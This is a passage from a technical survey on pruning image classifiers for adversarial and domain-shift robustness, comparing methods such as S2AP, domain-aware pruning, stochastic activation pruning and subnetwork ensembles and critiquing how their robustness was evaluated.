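*S2AP* reports a search over six values of $\gamma$ from 0.00075 to 0.01, using masks at 90% sparsity, and uses the chosen value at the other sparsities too. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 0.001 for ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-4 and at 0.0025 for VGG-16, and was lower on either side. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the best value was 0.0075.

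The additional gradient computation takes little compute compared with a ten-step attack. With it, pruning ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27, an increase of 21%. Across seven combinations of network and dataset, the increase ranged from 6% to 23%.

### How much of the gain comes from the mask?

S2AP also changes the fine-tuning. The original versions of HARP and HYDRA fine-tune with the TRADES loss. S2AP instead minimises that loss under the small change to the surviving weights that raises it most, which is a form of the sharpness-aware training discussed in the section on testing. Its final results therefore reflect both a new way of choosing the mask and a new way of training the weights.

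An appendix-style comparison helps to separate them, because it measures the masks before any fine-tuning. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the original method first in each pair:

| Method and sparsity | Before fine-tuning: original | Before: S2AP | After fine-tuning: original | After: S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, 80% | 48.88 | 49.55 | 48.86 | 50.10 |
| HARP, 90% | 49.42 | 49.60 | 49.47 | 50.34 |
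| HARP, 95% | 49.04 | 48.43 | 48.29 | 49.50 |
| HARP, 99% | 40.99 | 41.86 | 42.24 | 42.98 |
| HYDRA, 80% | 48.56 | 48.98 | 47.55 | 48.30 |
| HYDRA, 90% | 47.41 | 48.06 | 46.76 | 47.27 |
| HYDRA, 95% | 45.55 | 45.61 | 42.95 | 44.21 |
| HYDRA, 99% | 35.15 | 36.74 | 36.10 | 37.24 |

After fine-tuning, S2AP leads in every row by 0.5 to 1.3 points. For HARP, each gain exceeds the standard deviation of either version. For HYDRA, all four gains are smaller than the standard deviation of the original method, which ranges from 0.81 to 1.41 points, so each gain alone is weak evidence.

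At 95% sparsity, most of HYDRA's gain from S2AP came from fine-tuning, during which the ordinary version lost 2.6 points of robust accuracy and the S2AP version lost 1.4. HYDRA's mask was only 0.06 points better with S2AP, and HARP's was 0.61 points worse, so the masks do not explain the gains at this sparsity. At 80% sparsity, S2AP improved HARP's mask by 0.67 points and the final network by 1.24, so the mask may account for about half of that gain.

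On VGG-16, the masks improved much more, but the advantage mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. At 99% sparsity, S2AP raised the accuracy of HARP's mask from 24.22% to 36.41%, but the two versions scored 41.38% and 42.04% once fine-tuned. A direct test would fine-tune both masks with the same loss, which *S2AP* does not do.

Masks over random weights give a cleaner comparison because they involve no fine-tuning. Adding S2AP to the method of Fu and colleagues raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 points at 80%, 90% and 95% sparsity, but lowered it by 1.6 points at 99%. These effects are small and inconsistent, like those for most of the ResNet-18 masks in the table.

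*S2AP* also compares changing the scores with changing the weights during the mask search. Changing the scores gave better masks for both methods at all four sparsities, by 1.5 to 2.9 points. But changing the weights gave masks that were 0.6 to 2.8 points worse than the original masks, so most of the difference comes from this harm and much less from the benefit of changing the scores.

The results on other data vary. On ImageNet, S2AP improved the fine-tuned ResNet-50 at every sparsity, by 1.0 to 2.8 points with HARP and 1.3 to 4.1 with HYDRA. On SVHN, adding S2AP to HYDRA with Wide ResNet-28-4 lowered robust accuracy from 43.99% to 38.89% at 95% sparsity. At 99% sparsity, it raised robust accuracy from 31.24% to 42.43% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.05% to 85.80%. The reported standard deviations are about one point, so they probably leave out an important source of variation in these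 runs.

The gains were mostly below one point on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions. At sparsities up to 50%, S2AP also added 1.1 to 1.4 points to a small vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model.

### Flatness and mask stability

The argument for S2AP is that scores in a flat region of the loss produce a more stable mask. Sharpness is usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which was lower with S2AP in most cases. However, the true second derivatives with respect to the scores are zero almost everywhere, as is the true gradient. The reported eigenvalues come from the straight-through estimator and describe how the loss would curve if mask entries could vary continuously.

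A second measure avoids this problem by changing the trained scores and recording the actual rise in loss. At the largest change tested, the loss for ResNet-18 with HARP at 80% sparsity rose by 0.203 with S2AP and 0.221 without it. For Wide ResNet-28-4 at 99% sparsity, the loss rose slightly more with S2AP, by 0.094 compared with 0.090.

To measure mask stability, *S2AP* counts the entries that differ between the first mask $m_0$ and the mask $m_t$ after epoch $t$:

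$$h_t = \frac{\|m_0 \oplus m_t\|_1}{|m_0|}.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ marks each entry where the masks disagree, and $|m_0|$ is the number of entries. If a mask keeps 10 of 100 connections and training replaces three of them, six entries differ and $h_t$ is 0.06. The maximum of $h_t$ is twice the density, which is 0.02 at 99% sparsity, so values at different sparsities are not directly comparable.

S2AP generally kept the masks closer to the first mask for ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet-28-4. For VGG-16, the masks often moved further from it, especially at lower sparsities, yet robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 still improved. Staying close to the first mask therefore cannot fully explain the improvement in robustness.

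Stability is not always desirable either. If the scores never changed, the mask would be perfectly stable, but HYDRA would be left with its initial magnitude mask. The distance between masks from consecutive epochs would be more informative, since it should shrink as training settles, however much the mask has changed since initialisation. Comparing the final masks of runs with different random seeds would test whether the choice of connections is reproducible.

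### Using disagreement between domains

Training data from several domains can indicate which connections are likely to be useful on shifted data. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini, 2026) starts from the idea that a connection is more likely to help on unfamiliar data if different domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, push its weight in the same direction during training.

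For connection $i$, let $g_{k,i}$ be the gradient of the loss on domain $k$ with respect to the weight. With $K$ domains, the domain sensitivity is

$$d_i = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{m<n} \mathrm{sign}(g_{m,i})\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{n,i}).$$

It averages over all pairs of domains, counting −1 for agreement and +1 for disagreement. Single batches give noisy signs, so the method uses a moving average $\bar d_i$, which keeps 92% of its old value at each update. It then shifts the score before computing the keep probability:

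$$p_i = \sigma(s_i - \alpha\, \bar d_i).$$

The weights stay frozen, and gradients reach the scores through Gumbel-softmax masks. A separate penalty on the squared difference between the expected and target densities drives the pruning.

The value of $d_i$ is $-1$ when all three domains agree and $1/3$ when they split two against one, so the shift protects connections more strongly than it penalises them. At $\alpha = 2$, a connection with a score of 0 has a keep probability of 0.88 if all three domains always agree and 0.34 if one always disagrees. If the signs are random, the domains all agree a quarter of the time, so $d_i$ averages zero and the shift vanishes.

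Because the shift is added to a trainable score, training can cancel it when keeping or removing a connection clearly lowers the loss. The shift matters most for connections whose removal hardly changes the loss. Agreement across domains also doesn't guarantee that a connection is useful. Training on every domain may move its weight towards zero, in which case movement pruning would lower its score while this rule protects it.

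The description gives two different rules for the final mask. The rule in the main text keeps a connection if its learned score $s_i$ is above zero, but the algorithm applies this threshold to the shifted score. With $\alpha = 2$, a score of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 1/3, the first rule keeps the connection and the second removes it. The second rule is safer because it matches the masks used in training.

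### Results on unseen domains

Sazdar and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 on five collections of images. For each test, they left one domain out of training and measured accuracy on it. They took all sparsities from a single run that aimed for 99.9%, without fine-tuning:

| Dataset | Dense | 40% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 80% result relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 100.4% |
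| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 94.1% |
| OfficeHome | 67.7 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 92.0% |
| TerraIncognita | 54.2 | 51.1 | 46.4 | 85.6% |
| DomainNet | 43.6 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 99.8% |
| Average | 65.7 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 94.7% |

The paper claims that the method retains over 98% of the dense network's accuracy at 80% sparsity. This is true on PACS and DomainNet, but the average across datasets is about 95%. At 40% sparsity, the average gain is 0.2 points, with gains of about two points on PACS and OfficeHome and a loss of three on TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations.

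On PACS at 80% sparsity, magnitude pruning without fine-tuning reached 46.92%, compared with 86.0% for domain-aware pruning. But domain-aware pruning trained its mask for up to 100,000 steps, while magnitude pruning involved no training. The comparison therefore shows the value of learning a mask but gives little evidence about the domain signal. It also uses a dense PACS baseline of 84.38% instead of 85.7%, which makes the gain at 40% sparsity look larger.

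Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives a better test because it removes only the domain signal. On one unseen domain from each of four datasets, the versions with and without the signal performed almost identically at low sparsity, but the version with it did better on all four as sparsity rose. The paper gives these results only as curves averaged over three runs. They support using the signal at high sparsity, where it slows the decline in performance. At low sparsity, learning the mask on the source domains seems to be enough to produce the gains over the dense network, even without the signal.

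The effect of pruning also depends on the starting network. On OfficeHome, pruning a network trained with MIRO, which keeps features close to those of the pretrained network, improved accuracy by 0.3 points at 40% sparsity but lowered it by 5.6 points at 80%. CORAL, which aligns the features of different domains, left more room for improvement, and pruning its network to 80% sparsity still raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

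### Domain-aware pruning under attack

Sazdar and colleagues also attacked the dense network and the version pruned to 80%. Neither had adversarial training. These are accuracies on unseen domains under PGD with five steps for the two smallest limits and ten for the others:

| Attack limit | PACS: dense | PACS: pruned | OfficeHome: dense | OfficeHome: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 61.67 | 75.87 | 39.30 | 47.60 |
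| 1/255 | 46.12 | 65.00 | 24.84 | 36.07 |
| 2/255 | 24.38 | 46.24 | 11.60 | 19.79 |
| 4/255 | 11.69 | 21.85 | 5.25 | 8.05 |
| 8/255 | 4.44 | 4.06 | 1.92 | 2.31 |

Pruning helped considerably against small changes, but at the usual limit of 8/255 both networks failed. Accuracy was much higher under FGSM, the one-step fast gradient method described earlier. At the same limit on PACS, the dense network had 46.36% accuracy and the pruned one 50.04%.

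A test with AutoAttack would show whether the gains at small limits are real. The experiment also lacks a pruned network with $\alpha = 0$, so any real gain could come from sparsity or mask training rather than from agreement between domains.

### Choosing the strength of a regulariser

Published coefficients are poor defaults. For the same VGG-16, Madaan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, a thousandfold difference. Sazdar and colleagues used values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2, depending on the dataset. We therefore have to choose the coefficients on validation data, and the following order avoids most of the problems above:

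1. Set aside validation data that resemble the conditions of use. For attacks, this means held-out images and an attack at least as strong as the one in training. For shifted data, it means an entire held-out domain.
2. Find a sparsity penalty that reaches the target density gradually, with the other coefficients at zero. Changing it later would alter the balance of the whole objective.
3. Train this baseline with several random seeds, using the same fine-tuning that the regularised version will get.
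4. Try coefficients that differ by factors of about three to ten, and then smaller steps around the best one.
5. Compare the networks at the intended sparsity, both before and after fine-tuning. Choose by the result after fine-tuning, and use the test data once, at the end.

The choice of validation data mattered in the experiments on domains. Accuracy on the source domains stayed almost perfect as the networks became sparser, so it did not reveal the losses on unseen domains. On OfficeHome, the checkpoints chosen by validation on the source domains had an average sparsity of 74% and an accuracy of 64.2% on unseen domains, whereas the checkpoint at 40% sparsity had reached 69.9%.

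The number of runs limits how small a gain we can detect. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as they do for HYDRA at 99% sparsity, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.1 points. For a one-point gain to be twice its standard error, we would need about 16 runs of each version.

Accuracy alone does not tell us whether to raise or lower a coefficient, but each one has more specific signs:

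| Coefficient | Signs that it is too small | Signs that it is too large |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, feature movement | Features move as much under attack as in the baseline | Features shrink towards zero, and clean and robust accuracy fall together |
| $\gamma$, changes to the scores | The temporary change swaps almost no connections | The loss at the changed scores is far higher, and the loss at the actual scores stops falling |
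| $\alpha$, domain sensitivity | The mask is almost the same as at $\alpha = 0$ | Agreement between domains determines the mask, even where the loss clearly favours another choice |
| Sparsity penalty | The network does not reach its target density | Most connections disappear early, and accuracy collapses |

Domain-aware pruning adjusts the sparsity penalty's coefficient during training to avoid both problems in the last row. The coefficient grows as the network approaches its target and as fewer connections remain. It also depends on the ratio between the task loss and the sparsity penalty. A moving average smooths the changes, and limits keep the coefficient between 0.5 and 50.

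If varying a regulariser's coefficient over a tenfold range changes validation accuracy no more than changing the seed does, the regulariser probably isn't contributing. Setting the coefficient to zero then saves computation and leaves one fewer value to tune.

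## Deploying one fixed mask or drawing a new one for each input

Once training has set the keep probabilities, the deployed network can use them in three ways. The simplest is to threshold them once and delete every connection outside the resulting mask. This can lower accuracy, but fine-tuning can recover much of the drop. The second is to store the probabilities and sample a new mask for each input. The third is to run each input through several masks and average the predictions.

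| | One fixed mask | New mask for each input | Average over $n$ fixed masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Surviving weights and their positions | All weights that might survive, and their keep probabilities | All weights that any mask keeps, and $n$ masks |
| Computation per input | One sparse pass | One sparse pass and the draw | $n$ sparse passes |
| Same answer to the same input | Yes | No | Yes |

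For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights and an average keep probability of 10%, a fixed mask leaves 1.12 million weights to store. Drawing a new mask for each input may require storing all 11.2 million, because the next input could use any connection whose keep probability is above zero. Averaging the outputs of ten networks that each keep 10% of the weights takes as many multiplications as running the unpruned network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) therefore describes choosing one network at random as an alternative that takes less computation than running them all. However, hardware can't exploit zeros as easily when their positions change with every input, and engineers can reproduce a wrong answer only if the system recorded the random draw.

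Drawing a new mask for each input gives up much of what pruning is meant to achieve. The main argument for it is security, since an attacker who knows the weights and keep probabilities still cannot know which mask the network will use on the image.

### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, applied this idea to activations, the outputs of a network's units. Removing an activation disables all the connections that lead out of that unit, but only for the current input. If a layer has activations $h_j$, the method makes $r$ draws with replacement and picks activation $j$ with probability $p_j$ each time. It keeps every activation that it picks at least once, which happens with probability $q_j$:

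$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}, \qquad q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

It then rescales the surviving activations by dividing each by its survival probability $q_j$. With four draws from activations of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the survival probabilities are 0.96, 0.73, 0.45 and 0.11. The smallest activation rarely survives, but when it does, rescaling raises it to 0.94.

The method needs no further training. Dhillon and colleagues added it to a normally trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with as many draws in each layer as the layer had activations. Clean accuracy fell from 89.8% to 83.3%. They attacked both networks by changing pixel values in steps of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, up to a total change of 4. Accuracy fell to 31.0% for the original network and 76.7% for the randomised one.

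Another result from Dhillon and colleagues suggests that their attack on the randomised network was missing adversarial examples that existed. When they computed the attack on the original network and applied the altered images to the randomised one, accuracy fell to 50.8%. An attack designed for a different network should not work better than one designed for the network under test. They attributed this result to the noise and computation involved in attacking a random network.

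In an appendix, Dhillon and colleagues report the test closest to probabilistic weight pruning. They applied the same sampling formula to weights instead of activations, without fine-tuning, and found no evident robustness across a range of sampling rates. Keeping a fixed set of the largest weights did not help either. With light pruning the network behaved much like the original, and with heavier pruning its clean accuracy dropped quickly.

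### The re-evaluation

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked stochastic activation pruning again, this time averaging the gradient over ten random draws at every step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$ (about 8/255).

They also counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image in all ten of ten runs, which strongly favours the defence. An image that fools the network in 40% of draws would pass this test about once in 10,000 attempts, and an image must fool it in 93% of draws to pass half the time. Accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.031$ was still below 10%, so the attack had found images that worked against nearly every draw.

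Athalye and colleagues also had to correct exploding gradients, which occurred because the method divides by survival probabilities that can be close to zero. This may be why sampling activations seemed to protect the network while sampling weights did not. A weight's survival probability does not depend on the image, so dividing by it does not disturb the gradient in the same way.

### Why one random draw misleads an attack

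An attacker facing random masks wants to raise the average loss over masks. The gradient for a single mask equals the gradient of this average plus noise. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the noise can send a pixel in the wrong direction. Averaging over $K$ draws reduces the noise:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K \nabla_x L(w\odot m_k,\, x^t,\, y)\Big)\Big).$$

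Averaging the gradient over several random masks is called expectation over transformation. Suppose that a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across masks, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient from a single mask has the same sign as the mean 58% of the time, compared with 74% for an average over ten masks and 98% for an average over a hundred. A one-step attack that uses a single mask therefore moves many pixels the wrong way. Measured robust accuracy is then too high, because there may still be altered images that the network misclassifies under most masks.

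An attack with many small steps can average out some of the noise by itself, because each step uses a new draw. In *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) applied stochastic activation pruning between two layers of a CIFAR-10 network and found that it barely helped against ordinary PGD. On average over several attack strengths, 29.40% of attacks failed, compared with 29.18% for the unprotected network. The gradient varied little between draws, with a standard deviation of 0.034.

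Averaging gradients over more masks does not always make an attack stronger. If brightening a pixel causes an error under one mask and darkening it causes an error under another, the two gradients can cancel, even though either change would cause an error under one of the masks. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) reports that commonly used PGD-based attacks overstate the robustness of systems that choose a network at random, and proposes an attack designed for such systems.

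### Repeated queries and majority votes

Even a correct estimate for one query can understate the risk in use. Suppose that an altered image fools 40% of the masks that the system might draw. A single query then fails with probability 0.40. If the attacker can submit the image five times and the draws are independent, at least one query fails with probability

$$1 - 0.6^5 = 0.92.$$

On images like this, the network would have 60% accuracy in a test that submits each image once, but only 8% against an attacker who gets five attempts per image.

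A majority vote reduces the risk from this image. With two classes and eleven independent masks, the vote fails only if at least six masks are wrong, which happens with probability 0.25. But if the system draws eleven new masks for every query, at least one of five attempts still succeeds with probability 0.76. Using the same eleven masks every time removes the benefit of repeating a query, because the vote on that image always gives the same result.

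An attacker who knows about the vote will optimise the image against it, for example by following the gradient of the average loss over many masks. If this raises the share of fooled masks from 40% to 60%, a vote of eleven fails with probability 0.75, which is worse than the 0.60 for a single random mask. Adding masks makes the vote more robust only when the image fools fewer than half of all masks. With 101 masks, the vote fails about 2% of the time when the image fools 40% of masks and about 98% of the time when it fools 60%.

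Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible when the attacker knows the network. They report that randomness can make a deployed defence less secure, and that removing it simplifies testing without weakening a defence that is truly robust. This still allows random masks during training. Similarly, *Faults That Fortify* (2026) describes training a network with the random hardware faults of a graphics chip at reduced voltage, then running it deterministically. Other work still randomises the deployed network. For example, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) multiplies the internal features by a new random mask on every pass and limits how fast the output can change with the input.

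### Switching between robust subnetworks

Sampling can only help if the masks have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues argue that random variants of one trained network share too many weaknesses, so an attacker can use the original network as a stand-in for all of them. Their method divides the network into blocks, trains several sets of weights for each block, and chooses one set per block at random. With 30 sets for each of two blocks, 69.70% of PGD attacks failed. But the system must store all 30 sets for each block, so it loses the storage savings that pruning is meant to provide.

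Fu and colleagues built random switching from their robust subnetworks. For each input, it picks one of six masks, with densities from 5% to 30%. The masks were trained on attacked images over the same random weights, so the method needs only one set of weights. They report additional memory of about 3% of the model. This matches the size of a single mask stored at one bit per 32-bit weight, so six uncompressed masks would need about 19%.

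The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 and 20 steps for each PGD attack, were:

| Attack on the switching system | Adversarially trained full network | Random switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73 | 77.49 |
| PGD on one subnetwork chosen at random | 50.19 | 63.93 |
| PGD on the average prediction of all six | 50.19 | 59.05 |
| PGD with gradients averaged over all six | 50.19 | 57.59 |
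| AutoAttack on one subnetwork chosen at random | 46.39 | 51.92 |

In the first PGD test and the AutoAttack test, the attacker and the system chose their subnetworks independently, so they chose the same one only one time in six. The two adaptive PGD attacks, which took all six subnetworks into account, lowered accuracy by a further five to six points. AutoAttack lowered it even more while targeting only one subnetwork, so the adaptive attacks were not especially strong. Fu and colleagues did not combine AutoAttack with knowledge of all six masks, so 51.92% is probably too high even for a single query.

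Repeated queries remove the advantage altogether. An attacker can prepare an image for one subnetwork and submit it until the system chooses that subnetwork, which takes at most ten attempts 84% of the time. The subnetwork with 20% of the weights had 42.55% accuracy under AutoAttack when tested alone, compared with 46.39% for the full network. If the attacker has unlimited attempts, the whole system's accuracy cannot exceed 42.55%.

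### Averaging subnetworks pruned by different criteria

Jung and Song (2025), in *Two is Better than One*, average the predictions of several subnetworks instead of choosing one at random. They prune a single adversarially trained network by four criteria: weight magnitude, the curvature of the loss, each unit's influence on the output, and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers. For each criterion they make three subnetworks, trained on partly different data. From these twelve they select a small group that tend to fail on different attacked images, and train the group jointly.

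To reach 80% sparsity overall, they prune each subnetwork to 95%, so four subnetworks together use at most 20% of the weights. At each input, the system adds subnetworks one at a time until the average prediction is stable and confident enough. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, were:

| Method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no pruning | 87.05 | 56.14 | 48.02 | 1.00× |
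| HARP, 80% sparsity | 83.84 | 52.56 | 45.36 | 1.81× |
| Ensemble, 80% sparsity | 86.13 | 55.71 | 48.13 | 1.86× |

The ensemble matched the unpruned network under AutoAttack and beat HARP by 2.8 points. Stopping early, without adding more subnetworks, could interfere with gradient attacks, but turning this feature off changed robust accuracy by no more than 0.1 points at this sparsity. At 50% sparsity, stopping early raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.76% to 52.35%. Part of that gain could come from a less effective attack, so attacking the full average would be a useful test.

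Using four criteria does not seem to explain the improvement. When Jung and Song trained all the subnetworks on the same data, accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.74%, almost the same as HARP's. The joint training also matters. Removing a penalty on confident mistakes lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 48.13% to 36.37%, and removing the penalty that keeps the subnetworks sparse lowered it to 31.59%.

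HARP's result also depends on the training loss. In the 2025 rerun with TRADES, described in the section on layer keep rates, HARP reached 48.86% at the same sparsity, slightly more than the ensemble in the table. With TRADES, the ensemble reached 51.53%, so it still leads when the losses match, although the two TRADES results come from different groups.

The ensemble's advantage shrinks as its subnetworks become sparser. At 95% sparsity, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.69%, slightly below Flying Bird's 46.10%. The comparison with HARP at this sparsity is unreliable because Jung and Song list the same HARP results at 90% and 95% under all four attacks. They attribute the ensemble's decline to a loss of diversity, and acknowledge that training many subnetworks takes more computation than pruning one.

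## Testing whether a pruned network is robust

Many of the gains in the previous sections shrank when a later test changed the training loss, the pruning rate of each layer or the attack. To tell whether pruning itself affects robustness, we have to compare networks that differ only in their pruning and attack them equally hard.

### The procedure in order

1. Fix the total sparsity and state which weights count towards it, since some methods leave out biases and normalisation layers. Record the keep rate of every layer as well.
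2. Start every method from the same pretrained network, and fine-tune with the same loss, data and number of epochs. Fine-tuning can change robust accuracy more than the choice of connections does.
3. Add two baselines: the dense network, trained for as long as the pruned ones, and a random mask with the same layer keep rates and the same fine-tuning.
4. Attack each network after pruning and fine-tuning, using its own weights and mask.
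5. Use AutoAttack at a stated limit. Add an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence, if the network samples its masks or has anything else that could disturb its gradients.
6. Repeat everything from several random seeds, and with several masks per seed if the masks are random.
7. Report clean and robust accuracy together, each with its spread.

The baselines let us measure the robust accuracy lost to sparsity separately from the accuracy gained by choosing connections well. Suppose the dense network has 50% robust accuracy, the random mask 44% and the new method 47%. Sparsity then lowers robust accuracy by six points, and choosing the connections recovers three of them. Without the random mask, we could not tell whether the method contributed anything beyond its layer rates and fine-tuning.

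*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites an older checklist for attacks, which includes adaptive attacks, a diverse set of attacks and a convergence check. If doubling the number of steps noticeably lowers accuracy, the attack had not converged. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the limit on perturbation size grows. A direct attack that does worse than one made for another network is a warning sign, as it was for stochastic activation pruning. In *AttackBench*, Cinà (2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the customary ones, which can overestimate robustness.

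A strong attack can also lower accuracy so far that networks can't be usefully compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack pushed nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. Tests of such networks are more informative at smaller perturbation limits, such as those at which the domain-aware pruning of Sazdar and colleagues showed its largest gains.

The number of test images limits the precision. At 50% accuracy, 1,024 images give a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Random masks add another source of variation, and several masks drawn from one trained network are not independent repetitions. With three seeds and five masks each, the variance of the average is

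$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{mask}}^2}{15}.$$

With three seeds and five masks per seed, if the standard deviation is 1.4 points between seeds and 0.5 between masks, the standard error of the mean is 0.82 points. Treating all 15 results as independent would give 0.38, less than half the correct value.

### The 2024 benchmark

Piras and colleagues classified the pruning methods in their survey by when and how they prune, including the criterion they use and whether they remove single weights or whole structures. They then tested methods at fixed sparsities using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The sparsities for methods that remove single weights were 90%, 95% and 99%.

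A common test was necessary because the original papers used different attacks. HARP's ablations used ten steps of PGD, Flying Bird's main results used 20, and HYDRA's used 50 with random restarts. Changing only the attack can shift a result by several percentage points. For HARP on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, Zhao and Wressnegger reported 50.36% robust accuracy under PGD, while the benchmark gives 45.50%. They also reported 45.53% under AutoAttack, so the lower benchmark figure is not a failure to reproduce their work.

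HARP performed best of the methods discussed here, and Flying Bird also did well at 99% sparsity. Magnitude pruning with LAMP's layer rates beat PwoA by eight points at that sparsity, so a new method should at least outperform this simple baseline.

Jung and Song write that earlier robust pruning methods all failed to maintain robustness at higher sparsity. HARP's results in the benchmark contradict this, but its results in the later rerun by *S2AP* support it. Both tests used ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack at 8/255:

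| Sparsity | HARP, 2024 benchmark | HARP, 2025 rerun | HARP with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.40 | 49.47 | 50.34 |
| 95% | 45.69 | 48.29 | 49.50 |
| 99% | 45.50 | 42.24 | 42.98 |

In the 2025 experiments, S2AP added less than one point at both 90% and 99% sparsity. If we compared only the first and last columns, it would seem to add five points at 90% and lower the score by two and a half at 99%. Most of the difference between those columns therefore comes from how the two groups trained their networks. Using the same attack makes results easier to compare, but a new method still needs a baseline that the same group trained in the same way.

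### Attacks made on another network

A transferred attack computes its altered images on one network and tests them on another. Two studies of ordinarily trained networks reached different conclusions about pruning, and both used transferred attacks for at least some of their results.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, found that pruning improved adversarial robustness, though not in every network. They removed filters or layers, fine-tuned the networks on clean images and attacked them with FGSM at 8/255. Removing 10% of the filters of ResNet-56 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a direct attack by 3.68 points. The best of five pruning criteria gave a gain of 4.29 points. MobileNetV2, a compact network, gained only 0.64 points, and VGG-16 lost 2.21 points.

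They also exchanged attacks between ResNet-56 and its pruned version:

| Network used to make the images | Accuracy of ResNet-56 | Accuracy of pruned ResNet-56 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | 21.60 | 32.73 |
| Pruned ResNet-56 | 33.91 | 25.28 |

On images made to attack the original network, the pruned one is 11 points more accurate. Jordao and Pedrini take this as further evidence that pruning makes networks more robust. However, the original network gains 12 points when tested on images made to attack the pruned one. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from using images made to attack a different network. Only the 3.68-point difference between the networks when each is attacked directly could come from pruning.

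Even this smaller gain is uncertain, because FGSM is a weak attack. The gain also depends on the training schedule. Training the pruned architecture from scratch for as many epochs as the original gave a gain of 3.64 points, but training it for twice as many epochs gave 1.64. Another experiment removed one filter at a time without fine-tuning. For about 80% of the filters, removal improved accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy by no more than one point. This count includes improvements of any size, so it may partly reflect small random changes in which images the network misclassifies under attack.

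Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, found little effect. They used seven attacks to alter CIFAR-10 test images against four ordinarily trained networks, then gave the same images to versions with 10% to 50% of the filters removed. Their reasoning was that an attacker can easily obtain a large public model, or train a similar one, but may not have the pruned version. These are the results for filters ranked by the Euclidean length of their weights:

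| Network | Clean: original | Clean: pruned | PGD: original | PGD: pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 79.2 | 80.0–83.7 | 7.4 | 4.1–6.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.3 | 81.3–86.9 | 7.1 | 6.7–7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.1 | 70.4–82.0 | 7.8 | 7.1–8.3 |
| VGG-19 | 79.6 | 81.1–82.1 | 7.7 | 7.3–8.3 |

The transferred attack should have favoured the pruned networks, but they did no better than the originals. An attacker with access to a pruned network could use these images or better ones, so the pruned results are upper bounds on accuracy under attack. This is good evidence that light filter pruning does not protect an ordinarily trained network against PGD.

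Vora and colleagues also conclude that pruning does not undermine robustness, but their evidence is weaker. A direct attack might have lowered the pruned networks' accuracy further, and the original networks' accuracy under attack was already below 8%, so pruning could not lower it much. Some results were also erratic. With a different pruning criterion, MobileNet's accuracy under PGD rose to 18.3% when they removed 10% of the filters, and fell to 4.6% when they removed 20%. Repeated runs would show whether the jump happened by chance in one training run.

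The results differ even for transferred FGSM. On transferred images, Jordao and Pedrini's pruned ResNet-56 scored 11 points higher than its original did under direct attack, while Vora and colleagues' pruned ResNet-50 scored 1.8 to 3.5 points lower than its original. How well an attack transfers depends on how similar the two networks remain after pruning and fine-tuning, so a test that uses only transferred images cannot separate the effect of this similarity from robustness.

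### Robustness to weight errors

Dangarikar and Merkel, whose fault-free results appear in the magnitude section, also examined weights that hardware faults leave stuck at zero. A stuck weight has the same effect as a pruned one, except that its position is random and no fine-tuning follows. A 40% fault rate is therefore equivalent to uniform random pruning with a keep probability of 0.6 and no rescaling.

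Their MNIST network had three convolutional layers, and its adversarial training used 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.3, on a scale where pixel values range from 0 to 1. After pruning and retraining, they set a growing share of the surviving weights to zero in software. At a fault rate of 40%, the averages and standard deviations over five runs were:

| Sparsity before faults | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
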